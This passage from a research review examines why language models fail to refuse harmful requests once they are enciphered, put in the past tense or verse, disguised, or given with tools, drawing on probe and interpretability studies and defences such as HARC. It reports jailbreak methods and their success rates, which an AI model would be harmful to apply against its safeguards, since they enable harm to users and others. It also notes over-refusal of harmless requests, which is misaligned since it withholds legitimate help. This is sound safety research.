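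They added controls to remove such errors. Harmful prompts in their data differed in length from harmless ones, and the encodings preserved that difference, so they compared the probe's results with what length alone could produce. They also required the probe to do clearly better than it did on encodings the base model couldn't read. They tested it on requests whose plain versions were not in its training data, because a probe can recognise a particular request without detecting that it is harmful.

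| Encodings that passed, out of 19 | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance test | 17 | 12 |
| Allowing for length | 6 | 7 |
| Also beating the unreadable encodings | 4 | 4 |
| Also tested on unseen requests | 3 | 4 |

No genuine cipher passed all the controls. Zhang and colleagues treat the ciphers as unmeasured, since a simple probe could miss harm that a model represents in another form. They did find evidence that the classifiers represented harm without acting on it in one encoding, which inserts invisible characters into otherwise ordinary text. About 8 in 100 harmful prompts showed this pattern in Llama Guard and 7 in 100 in WildGuard. This looks like a weak link between the signal and the verdict, but they didn't alter the signal to see whether the verdict would change.

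These figures are for safety classifiers, so they don't carry over to the assistants in Frank's study. The warning about probes still applies, because Frank also took a direction fitted to plain text and used it on enciphered prompts, without comparable controls. The rise in Phi-4-mini may be real, but on its own it is weak evidence of understanding.

### Can these models read a cipher at all?

Several results suggest that many open models can't decode some encoded requests at all. Llama-3.1-8B failed completely to decode 12 of the 19 encodings in *Unread or Unenforced?*, and Mistral-7B failed on 14. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), none of the models tested, including Qwen2.5-32B, could decode a common letter-substitution cipher. If a model can't recover the meaning at any layer, late recovery can't explain why it fails to refuse.

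The clearest evidence comes from training models to read the encoding. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied harm probes to prompts written in five character-level ciphers. Before the model had learned the ciphers, the probes ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Fine-tuning the model on the ciphers raised this figure to as much as 98.85 percent, without retraining the probes. This suggests that once a model can read a cipher, it represents harm in enciphered text much as it does in plain text.

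But a probe can also miss harm in text that a model can read. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) reports that probes trained only on plain text had limited success with unfamiliar ciphers and improved when their training included a variety of ciphers. So the low scores Frank measured along the plain-text harm direction don't rule out a weak link.

A few additional measurements could separate failed binding from traces of cipher processing:

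- If the late signal reflects meaning, harmful requests in cipher should score higher than harmless requests in the same cipher and of the same length. A trace of cipher processing should raise both equally.
- Recovered meaning should allow an experimenter to match each enciphered request to its own plain version from the late states. A general response to ciphers wouldn't identify individual requests.
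- The signal should be stronger for requests that the model can restate correctly than for those it can't.
- Copying a late state into a neutral prompt should make the model produce text about the original request if the state contains its meaning.

A fine-tuned model like those in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* would be a good subject, because it can demonstrably read the cipher. Researchers could find the first layer at which harm becomes detectable and compare it with the layers that determine refusal. The model would still have to refuse unenciphered harmful requests after fine-tuning, since otherwise its failure to refuse enciphered ones would not be evidence about timing.

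The four possibilities for a rephrased request also predict different replies. If a model recovers the meaning too late to refuse, it should give an on-topic answer, but Frank's models mostly tried to decode the request. That fits better with the models not having recovered the meaning by the end of the prompt. They may still recover it afterwards, since *TrajGuard* (2026) reports that the harmful content of an enciphered prompt can become detectable in a model's internal states while it writes its reply.

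### The depth at which altered text becomes readable

No published study has measured the layer at which an ordinary model recovers the meaning of an enciphered request. Results on text altered in simpler ways suggest that recovery takes several layers. In *Word Form Matters* (2025), models recovered the meaning of words with scrambled letters gradually across layers. They relied mainly on the form of the word and directed more attention to it as the scrambling got worse.

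Whole-word substitutions give similar evidence. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) replaced words consistently throughout a set of examples and used the logit lens to see which words Llama 3.1 was predicting. As the model saw more examples, its deeper layers came to favour the substitutes over the original words. They showed no clear preference when the substitutions were inconsistent. So the model had learned the rule, but it could have started applying it in early layers, where the logit lens is hard to interpret.

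Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025) report in *In-Context Representation Hijacking* that a word's harmful meaning in context emerged in Llama-3-8B after layer 12, the layer where refusal is easiest to control. But they also suggest that a mixture of harmful and harmless meanings might be too weak to trigger refusal. Layer 12 is only the extraction layer, so a meaning that emerges soon after it may still affect refusal.

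The best layer-by-layer figures for a cipher come from text a model writes. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama to write its reasoning in a simple substitution cipher. They used the logit lens at each word to check whether the plain English version was readable in the model's internal state. It was most readable around layer 58 of 80 and much less readable at layer 40.

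Arditi and colleagues extracted the refusal direction from layer 25 of the related Llama-3-70B. The comparison is misleading evidence that a model recovers a cipher's meaning far too late to refuse. A model writing in cipher starts with a word and has to encode it, whereas a model reading a cipher has to recover the word. The logit lens also tends to detect words late, as it did for ordinary translation tasks in Llama-2-70B.

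### Other encodings and larger models

Frank's main cipher results come from one kind of cipher and three models with at most 8 billion parameters. He also tried two other encodings on eight political prompts in Qwen and saw a similar loss of signal, but he considers this sample too small to generalize from. No 2026 study has repeated the whole sequence, from the missing signal at the gate to the restored refusals, with another encoding or a larger model.

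Larger models may have more layers in which to recover a request's meaning before refusal starts. Frank searched for gates in 12 models of up to 72 billion parameters, and in all four pairs from the same family, the best candidate head was at a greater relative depth in the larger model. It was at layer 13 of 26 in the smaller Gemma-2 model and layer 38 of 42 in the larger one, and at layer 17 of 36 and layer 56 of 64 in the two Qwen3 models. If these candidates start refusals in the same way as the smaller models' gates, a large model could decode a request at a much later layer and still refuse it.

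These locations are uncertain, however. Frank ran knockout tests only in the three small models, and the candidates in the larger ones could be heads that help word a refusal. In Llama-3.3-70B, output attribution pointed to a head in layer 77. A search for heads whose contribution changed under the cipher pointed to one in layer 26, and swapping that head's state had a larger effect. The model could therefore decode an enciphered request too late for a gate at layer 26 but early enough for one at layer 77.

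Larger models are also more likely to understand the request. In the 2023 tests of Wei and colleagues, a standard text encoding confused GPT-3.5 Turbo but not GPT-4, though GPT-4 still gave mostly unclear replies to requests in a letter-substitution cipher. Fang and Marks couldn't get any of the open models they tried, including DeepSeek-R1, to reason coherently in cipher through prompting alone, but Claude 3.5 Haiku could. The models that outside researchers can inspect are therefore often unable to read the cipher. It is most plausible that a model recovers the meaning too late to refuse when its internal states are closed to those researchers.

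## Do paraphrases, changes of tense and verse produce the same harm signal?

A request in the past tense or in verse still uses ordinary words, so a model doesn't have to decode it first. This makes the late-meaning explanation less likely than it is for ciphers, though a model may still need several layers to work out what a metaphor refers to. Rewording can also change the request itself, which translation and encoding mostly don't do. For example, a change of tense can turn a request for instructions into a question about history, in which case a weaker harm signal may be accurate.

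### When is a reworded request still the same request?

Suppose one person asks how to repair a punctured bicycle tyre, and another asks how cyclists repaired punctures in the 1950s. A short history of rubber patches would answer the second question without helping the reader fix a tyre, but a list of steps would answer both questions. The wording of the second question alone doesn't show which answer the person wants.

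Researchers could test whether a reworded request is equivalent to the original by comparing what the answers would enable someone to do. They could remove the refusal direction from a copy of the model, so that it answers both versions, and collect several answers to each. Judges who see only the answers would then rate how much practical help they give. If both sets are about equally useful, the two requests are the same for the purposes of refusal, and a weaker harm signal for the reworded one is an error. If the answers to the reworded request are much less useful, a weaker signal is appropriate. Many rewordings would fall in between, and for those a model could reasonably give the background and leave out the steps.

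### How often do models answer?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that GPT-4o answered 1 percent of 100 harmful requests in direct form. When the requests were rephrased in the past tense, it answered 57 percent with one attempt per request and 88 percent with up to 20. The judge model compared each reply with the original request rather than the past-tense version, which comes close to the test of practical help. A second judge model lowered the 88 percent figure to 65 percent, so the result depends considerably on how much help counts as an answer. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the rate was 78 percent, but many of its answers were less useful. For example, it sometimes explained in general terms how to write an article instead of writing it.

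The future tense had a smaller effect, with a 61 percent success rate on GPT-4o. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety training may contain more requests about the future, or that models may treat questions about the past as more benign. They didn't measure internal states, so they couldn't test either idea. There is some evidence in the summaries of o1's reasoning, where the model identified a past-tense request as possibly harmful but often answered anyway because the request was about history. Late recognition of the request's meaning can't explain those answers. They look like the result of a weak link between detecting harm and refusing, or of a sensible allowance for history that the model applied too widely.

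These results are now dated, and fine-tuning easily closed the gap. When 5 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's fine-tuning examples were refusals of past-tense requests, the success rate of such requests fell from 74 percent to zero. The model also became more cautious in general, refusing 22 percent of borderline harmless requests, up from 3 percent.

Verse had a similar effect on newer models. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models with 20 hand-written poems and reported an average success rate of 62 percent. For harmful requests that another model had turned into verse, the average was about 43 percent. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were current at the end of 2025, so these rates may not hold for the models of late 2026.

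Bisconti and colleagues accept that putting a request into verse shifts its meaning slightly. They checked that the automatically generated poems stayed in the same hazard category, which is a looser standard than checking that answers to them would give equal practical help. They also counted a reply as unsafe if it engaged willingly with a harmful request, even without usable instructions, so some of the 62 percent may be replies of no practical use.

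### Disguised requests weaken refusal more than harm

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured harm and refusal separately in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They split the models' internal states into features and looked for those whose suppression made the models answer harmful requests. They classed features that mattered for all seven tested categories of harm as refusal features, and those that mattered only for some categories, such as violence or drugs, as harm features.

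The harm features help activate the refusal features. Suppressing the harm features lowered the activity of the refusal features by 48 percent in Gemma and 51 percent in Llama. Suppressing random sets of features, each 100 times larger, lowered it by 5 percent in Gemma and 19 percent in Llama.

Yeo and colleagues then took harmful requests from WildJailbreak that a model had reworded to look harmless. They had GPT-4o turn each one back into explicit wording and compared the two versions:

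| Model | Result for the disguised request | Fall in refusal features | Fall in harm features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Answered | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Refused | 18% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answered | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refused | 10% | 5% |

The large falls in refusal features partly reflect how the cases were selected. For the answered requests, the comparison covers only cases in which the model refused the explicit version and answered the disguised one, so refusal had to differ. The harm features are more informative. In Llama they kept 90 percent of their activity when the model answered, as the weak-link explanation predicts. In Gemma they lost about half, so the disguise also weakened the harm signal. But Gemma still refused requests whose harm features had fallen by 30 percent, so a moderate loss doesn't by itself prevent refusal.

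The Gemma result may overstate the loss of the harm signal. Yeo and colleagues chose all their features from those most similar to the refusal direction, and the large differences came mainly from the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt, where refusal forms. Some of Gemma's "harm" features could therefore be early parts of refusal. With only two models, it is also unclear whether the contrast reflects their size or family, since even identically trained models can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks.

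The disguise also can't explain all of the failures. Both models answered about 70 percent of the disguised requests, but Gemma refused only 38 percent of the explicit versions and Llama only 42 percent. When a model didn't refuse the explicit version, the disguise can't be what prevented a refusal. Either the model would have answered the request anyway, or GPT-4o's explicit version had lost some of the harm.

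Different kinds of attack probably act on different steps. Chua and colleagues found that giving the model a persona lowered its refusal signal but left its harm signal intact, while an automated rewriting attack lowered the harm signal.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) offers some evidence on timing from 200 disguised requests that models refused, also from WildJailbreak, using Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B. It identifies the layer where the harm reading rose most, typically between layers 14 and 18, and removes the harm direction there. It reports that this substantially reduced refusals. In Llama-3-8B, which is closely related to Llama-3.1-8B, refusal can still change until about the low twenties, so a rise at layers 14 to 18 comes early enough to affect it. The experiment left out the requests that the models answered, in which the harm reading might rise later or not at all.

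### What attention patterns reveal about verse

*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed internal study of verse, but it covers only one model, Qwen3-14B. The model gave unsafe replies to 10.4 percent of harmful requests in prose and 46.9 percent of the same requests in verse.

Sorokoletova and colleagues first looked for a poetic device that could explain the difference. Using 30 pairs of poems and prose requests, they removed devices such as rhyme, metre and alliteration from the poems or added them to the prose. On average, changing one device switched the reply between safe and unsafe in about 16 percent of cases. Removing rhyme from the poems made 5 of 30 unsafe replies safe, and adding rhyme to the prose made 7 of 30 safe replies unsafe. They attribute those seven changes to the different vocabulary that the rhyme required.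 No single device was necessary or sufficient, but the presence of explicitly harmful words made a consistent difference.

They then recorded attention while the model wrote the first 50 tokens of its reply. Attention weights measure how strongly each new token draws on each earlier one. The researchers averaged these weights within each combination of three stretches of the reply, four groups of layers and six kinds of prompt token, such as figurative language, harmful content and punctuation. This gave 72 numbers per prompt. A probe using these numbers could tell verse from prose with 98.5 percent accuracy. Separate probes for prose and verse predicted whether the reply was unsafe with only about 66 percent accuracy.

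Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the model recognises verse but processes it largely independently of detecting harm. The first claim is plausible, though the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, and the probe relied heavily on punctuation and function words. The second claim goes beyond the data. The researchers did not measure a harm direction, and attention weights show where information comes from but not what it is. The model was also already writing a refusal or an answer during those 50 tokens. If the 72 numbers barely separate safe replies from unsafe ones at that stage, they are probably too coarse to show how the model handled harm.

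The finding about vocabulary is more useful, but it has two possible explanations. Without explicit words, the model's harm signal may be weaker, or the signal may still be present while refusal depends on the words. Measuring activations along Qwen3-14B's harm direction at the end of each poem would help distinguish the two explanations.

### The same request with tools available

The setting of a request can also change while its text stays the same. Many models can now call tools, such as programs that search a database or send a message. Tools don't make a harmful request milder and, if anything, let the model give more practical help, because it can carry out the action itself. If a model refuses less often when it has tools, the drop is therefore hard to defend as a correct response to a different request.

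Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters the same harmful requests in conversation and with tools. Every model refused less often with tools. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1 percent of the requests in conversation, but 9.6 percent when it had tools and was told to use them. The refusal rate of Gemma-4-12B, a 2026 model, fell less, from 93.5 to 78.0 percent. When Llama could see the tools but was told to reply in prose, it still refused only 55.1 or 39.5 percent of the requests, depending on the system prompt.

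A harm direction from the conversations could still separate harmful from harmless tool requests, ranking a random harmful one above a random harmless one 76 to 91 percent of the time. But the signal differed between the two settings. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm directions from conversations and from tool requests had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 in the deepest layer examined, compared with 0.99 for directions from two halves of the same data. The neurons that contributed most to the harm reading also differed.

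The main evidence for a weak link is that, at the same harm reading, the models refused more often in conversation than with tools. Among the third of requests with the lowest readings, the two refusal rates differed by 43 to 98 percentage points. In all eight models, a tool request needed a higher reading before refusal became more likely than not. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that tools change how a model converts the harm signal into refusal.

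This is probably right, but readings from the two settings may not be directly comparable. Adding tools shifted the models' internal states along the harm direction about as much as along random directions. If that shift raises every reading by 3, for example, a tool request at 8 is equivalent to a conversational one at 5, and the model may seem to refuse only at a stronger harm signal when its baseline is simply higher. Measuring each reading relative to harmless requests in the same setting would avoid this problem. The settings also differed in their added instructions and in how the researchers detected refusals.

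### Do harm probes only read the wording?

All these results assume that a harm reading reflects harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes mostly learn how harmful test requests are worded. They trained probes on the last-layer states of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using standard sets of harmful and harmless requests. The probes were at least 98 percent accurate on similar requests, but their accuracy fell by 4 to 99 percentage points on new datasets. One probe for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.5 percent to 41.7 percent on one new set of harmful requests and to 29.0 percent on another.

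Wang and colleagues added several controls to find out what the probes had learned:

- A simple classifier that saw only word counts was usually more than 95 percent accurate on the original data, so a probe could do well there without representing meaning.
- GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of requests with harmless content but kept the grammar and length. The probes correctly called only 8 to 37 percent of these cleaned requests harmless.
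- After GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned requests to remove their typical phrasing, the probes got 83 to 100 percent of them right.
- On harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process, the probes raised false alarms 40 to 80 percent of the time.

The result for the cleaned requests is the most damaging, because a probe that classifies a harmless request as harmful based on its sentence pattern could easily miss a harmful request in verse. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the model does not represent the harm.

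However, the results reflect the training data more than the models. If harmful and harmless requests differ in both phrasing and harm, a probe can use either to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues make a similar point, reporting that the models classified requests with 96.5 to 100 percent accuracy when asked directly. But that test used kinds of dataset that word counts can separate, so it doesn't prove that the models judged meaning. Asking the models about the cleaned requests would have been more informative.

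A related argument is that a direction built from the contrast between refusing and agreeing phrases may separate commands from descriptions, whatever they are about, because refusals mostly state what the model can't do, while helpful replies often give instructions. A past-tense question would then escape refusal because it no longer looks like a command. This is a good reason to distrust directions built this way, but it is a weaker objection to the method of Arditi and colleagues, which largely cancels what harmful and harmless instructions have in common. A missing command also can't explain the results for the hand-written poems, which still contained explicit instructions.

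### Tests with matched wording

The obvious reply to the objection is to match the wording and see whether probes still work. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, did this with Falcon-Mamba-7B, which is not a transformer. It replaces attention with a running summary of the text:

h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_{t−1} + (Δ_t B_t) x_t,

where x_t is the current input, h is the summary, A is a fixed matrix and B_t selects what enters the summary. The step size Δ_t controls how much each token writes into it.

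Bosco and Srinivasan generated harmful and harmless requests from the same sentence templates and matched the actions for length. A probe limited to surface features ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 54 percent of the time, close to chance. A probe on the step size did so 95 percent of the time, and one on the output of the same block 99 percent. This is strong evidence that a harm probe can use more than length and sentence structure. But when they left the hardest category of request out of the training data, the model's own harm probe fell to 78 percent, so the signal carried over only partly to a new category.

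Two other studies used transformers and compared probes with classifiers that saw the actual words. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, built 450 pairs of requests on the same topic in a similar form, one harmful and one legitimate, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an incident. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, a set in which harmful and harmless questions use the same alarming words. The scores are again the probability of ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one:

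| Test | Probes on internal states | Text-only classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Broad harmful and harmless sets | 0.996–0.999 | 0.976–0.987 |
| Schwarz's main set of 70 matched pairs, after training on broad sets | 0.701–0.860 | 0.535–0.567 |
| XSTest, on types of question left out of training | 0.878–0.931 | 0.728 |
| OR-Bench, a set from other authors, after training on XSTest | 0.669–0.840 | 0.640 |

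Wang and colleagues found that probes and text-only classifiers are almost equally good on broad sets. With matched wording both get worse, but the probes keep an advantage, so they detect something about harm that can't be detected from the words alone. On OR-Bench that advantage was small for some models. Tsatsos's probes also flagged 29 to 42 percent of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming requests, compared with at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions, so they had partly learned what sounds harmful.

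Probes trained on matched pairs do much better, scoring 0.980 to 0.995 on the main set. But text-only classifiers trained on such pairs also reached 0.865 to 0.955, and Schwarz found no clear evidence that internal states added anything to them on that set. A harmful action and a legitimate one usually need different words even when the topic is the same, so matching reduces differences in wording but doesn't remove them. The 54 percent result in the Falcon-Mamba test therefore rules out only the cues that its surface probe could use.

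### Separating harm from style

Probe readings also shift between datasets. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90 percent of the harmful requests in XSTest, but it caught only 19 to 34 percent of those in OR-Bench. A disguised request could likewise have a lower reading than the original only because its style is different.

The remedy is to reword harmless requests in the same way and measure all four groups. With invented readings, the result might be:

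| Invented harm readings | Harmful request | Harmless request | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present tense | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Past tense | 6 | −1 | 7 |

The harmful request's reading falls by 4 and the harmless request's by 3, so only one point of the loss is specific to harm. Yeo and colleagues compared disguised and explicit versions of harmful requests without subtracting the corresponding change for harmless requests, so style could account for part of the fall in Gemma's harm features. WildJailbreak also contains harmless requests in the disguised style, which would make this correction possible.

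A change of style could also weaken the link between the harm signal and refusal, as a fainter signal could in some languages. If the model refuses only when the reading is above 7, it will answer the past-tense request. Lowering the threshold to 5 for past-tense requests would restore the refusal without affecting harmless questions about history. If the difference between harmful and harmless requests had instead fallen from 8 to 1, no threshold would separate them well, and researchers would have to read the model's answers to tell whether it had missed the harm or correctly recognised a milder request.

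## Does refusal return once the model has begun to answer?

A model has more than one chance to refuse because it runs all its layers again for every token it writes. If a meaning forms too late in one pass to trigger refusal, but the model then writes it in plain words, the next pass can represent it early enough. A gate like the one Frank describes, which reads the prompt once per pass, could then respond.

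The written text has to express the request's meaning, though. A stock opening phrase gives the lower layers no new information about the request. Even when the text states the meaning plainly, the model has to break off an answer it has already started in order to refuse.

### A word the model wrote before representing it

The most detailed example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to a request for instructions to make a weapon. The request hid the weapon's name, so the model had to assemble the name from letters. Haiku wrote the name, gave one sentence of information and then refused to continue.

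To find out why, they built a substitute model that replaces the neurons in the feed-forward layers with features that have recognisable meanings. They traced which features influenced each word of the reply and checked the main links by changing features in Haiku itself.

The tracing suggests that Haiku did not recognise the danger before it answered. Separate groups of features each promoted part of the spelling, and their effects came together only in the output probabilities. Haiku never combined the letters into an internal representation of the weapon, so there was nothing to trigger a refusal. The late-meaning explanation assumes that the meaning forms in a late layer, but here the complete word first appeared in the output text.

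Once Haiku had written the word, it could read it like any other. Refusal still took a while:

| Point in the reply | Harm-related features, compared with a direct request | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the hidden word | Two candidates, at about 30% and 10% of their usual strength | No strong path towards refusal |
| After Haiku restated the request | Features for making the weapon, at about 80% | About a 5% chance of starting to refuse |
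| Start of the next sentence | Harmful-request features, combined with features for a new sentence | Refusal |

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku at first represented the weapon but didn't connect it with the request for instructions. They tested this by activating, at the hidden word, a feature that represents making the weapon, and Haiku could then refuse immediately. Activating features for the weapon in general raised the chance of refusal to 6 percent at most. This difference supports their explanation, although they had to make the first feature ten times as strong as it later became on its own.

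The remaining delay seems to come from grammar. Partway through the sentence, Haiku was very likely to finish the clause, even though it already represented the request as one for making a weapon. Wei and colleagues had predicted that pretraining would produce this kind of pull. The tracing doesn't fully explain the delay, because part of the mechanism lies in attention, which the method takes as given. When the researchers suppressed the new-sentence features but held attention fixed, Haiku mostly refused outright, but it went on complying when attention could change too.

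Grammar can also keep a refusal going. In *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey (2025) gave Haiku a harmless question about detecting the same weapon, with its name spelled unusually. Haiku refused and wrongly said the question was about making the weapon. Its opening words had committed it to refusing something, and making a weapon was a plausible thing to refuse. When they suppressed the refusal features, Haiku correctly named detection as the topic. So a refusal that sounds specific doesn't prove that the model understood the request.

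These are individual prompts to a 2024 model, and they were chosen partly because the method worked on them. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Harm and refusal signals during the answer

Chua and colleagues looked for a similar pattern across many prompts in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They took harm and refusal directions from the prompt, as Zhao and colleagues had, and added two directions from the reply. For these they averaged the residual stream over the first 32 tokens of each reply and computed

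response harm direction = (mean for harmful answers) − (mean for harmless answers)

response refusal direction = (mean for refusals) − (mean for harmful answers),

with each result scaled to length 1. The models normally refuse harmful requests, so the researchers obtained harmful answers by ablating the refusal direction.

They then measured three kinds of successful attack along all four directions. At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

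| Kind of attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewriting | Lower than for harmless requests | Present | Strong |
| Code-based | Close to harmless requests | Close to harmless requests | Weaker, but distinct from harmless replies |

Chua and colleagues conclude that the models recognise harmful content while writing it, even when they missed the harm in the prompt, but too late to change the course of the reply. That fits the Haiku case, but the evidence is correlational because they didn't restore or remove the signals during these attacks to see whether the outcome changed. Layer 27 is also above the low twenties, where refusal seems largely settled in the closely related Llama-3-8B, so a low refusal signal there could be a result of the model's decision to comply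 rather than its cause.

The results of the rewriting attack are hard to reconcile with their account. The models answered even though the attack left the refusal signal in the prompt active, so that signal can't be enough to produce a refusal.

The return of harm recognition may partly reflect the topic or style of the text, because a harmful answer resembles the harmful answers used to define the direction. The researchers also took each reading at the token where that kind of reply peaked, which makes finding a signal more likely. Harmless replies on the same dangerous topics, such as safety advice, would be a better comparison than general harmless replies.

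A signal that appears during the reply can be useful regardless of what it represents. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) uses a safety-enhanced version of a model to check the reply at intervals and stop it if necessary. Checking at intervals worked considerably better than checking only the finished reply.

### Training the two signals to rise together

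Chua and colleagues turned their measurements into a training method, HARC, which adjusts a small set of added weights. For a harmful prompt, the main loss is

max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_refusal),

where each p is the cosine between the model's state and the corresponding direction. Suppose a persona attack gives p_harm = 0.6 and p_refusal = 0.1. The loss is then 0 + 0.4, and training strengthens the refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the loss penalises any positive value of either p. The same rules apply to the response directions. Two further terms teach the model to write refusals to harmful requests and keep its replies to harmless ones close to the original model's.

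Chua and colleagues call this "coupling", but no term in the loss links the two signals directly. Training raises each signal separately, and they become linked because both rise on harmful prompts. After training, the harm and refusal directions were much more similar in the trained layers.

| Score from 0 to 1, lower is better | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Qwen2.5-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
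| Average for four attacks | 0.430 | 0.092 | 0.632 | 0.133 |
| Code-based attack only | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.340 |
| Refusals of harmless requests in XSTest | 0.109 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.026 |

After the training, attack scores fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen. Chua and colleagues call these scores success rates, but they are average judge ratings, rescaled from a 1–5 scale to a 0–1 scale. If every reply were rated 2, the rating for warnings and general information, the "success rate" would be 0.25. The training clearly made replies less harmful on average, but these figures don't show what share of attacks still succeeded.

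Coupling added protection, but applying it to both the prompt and the reply added no more than applying it to one. Using both did lead to fewer refusals of harmless requests. In Llama, the average for three attacks fell from 0.233 without coupling to 0.120 with coupling on the prompt, 0.113 with coupling on the reply and 0.120 with both. In Qwen, coupling on the prompt alone did best. These results don't establish that the trained models became safer by catching harm partway through an answer.

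The weak result for code-based attacks is consistent with the measurements, because training can't easily strengthen a harm signal that is barely present. Llama-3.1-70B improved more on the code-based attack, from 0.688 to 0.242, but this was still by far its highest score after training.

### Decoding the request before answering it

A more direct approach is to have the model rewrite the request plainly first. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) tried this with Arabic in Latin letters, Hindi in a standard transliteration, and English with digits replacing some letters. Each model converted the harmful request to its normal script, then received the result as a new request.

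Five open models were each tested on three ways of writing, with 50 requests per combination. Refusal rose in 11 of the 15 combinations. It rose most for Gemma-3-4B on transliterated Hindi, from 34 to 86 percent. The model refused every one of these requests in normal Hindi script, so decoding closed 79 percent of the gap between the two scripts. Gains were smaller for Arabic in Latin letters, which has no standard spelling and was decoded less accurately. Across the 15 combinations, more accurate decoding was associated with closing more of the gap (a correlation of 0.62).

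This is closest to the case in which the meaning never forms, although it resembles late meaning repaired by a second pass because a suitable instruction can make the meaning form. Without the decoding step, the models usually didn't give harmful answers. Across ten models, 64 percent of replies to the Arabic requests in Latin letters were off topic, and only 1 percent of replies in the whole experiment contained specific harmful content. The models could often identify the meaning when asked. Qwen3-4B picked the right meaning from four similar ones 78.5 percent of the time for these Arabic requests, yet it refused only 5 percent of them. The models seem able to recover the meaning but often don't do so in ordinary processing.

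The position of the decoded text probably matters too. In Bin Safi's test, the text arrived as a new user request, much like the requests in safety training. When a model decodes a request within its own reply, as Haiku did, the plain words appear after the answer has begun. The decoding test also used only harmful requests, so it can't show whether the extra step makes models refuse harmless requests more often.

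### Does written reasoning do the same job?

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before their visible reply. They could decode a request there before starting an answer, which would avoid the tendency to finish a sentence once it has begun. Some developers train models to consider safety at this stage. In deliberative alignment, a model first learns from examples to recall written safety policies and reason about them, and then receives rewards based on a judge model's assessment. GPT-OSS-20B was trained this way, which may help explain its low attack success rate in low-resource languages, although other differences between the models could also explain it.

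The content of the reasoning does affect refusal. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had four open models write five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, and five replies from each chain. Replies to the same prompt varied much less when they followed the same chain. On the prompts where the choice of chain mattered most, the first sentence often settled the outcome for a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. For one request, two openings that differed by a few words led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 out of 1. For GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome on such prompts settled more gradually, as we would expect if the model is weighing the request.

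Reasoning can change whether a model refuses without improving that decision. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, compared four open models with and without reasoning. For 70 to 97 percent of prompts, reasoning didn't change whether the model usually refused or complied. With reasoning on, three models became more likely to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both. A probe at the first token of the reasoning could predict the final outcome fairly well, ranking a refusal above a compliant reply 84 to 95 percent of the time. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning.

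The two studies are compatible, because reasoning can matter for a minority of prompts even if most outcomes are predictable from the start. Neither study was designed to test encoded requests. Reasoning matters most for those, since a model can't make an informed decision about a request it hasn't decoded.

Results for harmful aims that a model has to infer are more encouraging. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, spread the parts of a harmful request through a longer text. With low reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B gave safe replies in 12 percent of cases in the longest texts, and with high effort in 63 percent. "Safe" includes any reply that fell short of completely fulfilling the request, so these are not refusal rates. For GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers also used the written reasoning to classify the failures:

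| Reasoning effort | Safe reply | Harm not recognised | Warned but answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

Most of the improvement came from cases where the model had put the request together but hadn't recognised it as harmful. Replies that warned of the harm and then answered also became rarer, but their share of all failures rose from 22 to 43 percent. More reasoning seems to improve the model's recognition of harm more than its ability to refuse once it has recognised it. The division between the two kinds of failure is approximate because the written reasoning may not reflect everything the model represents.

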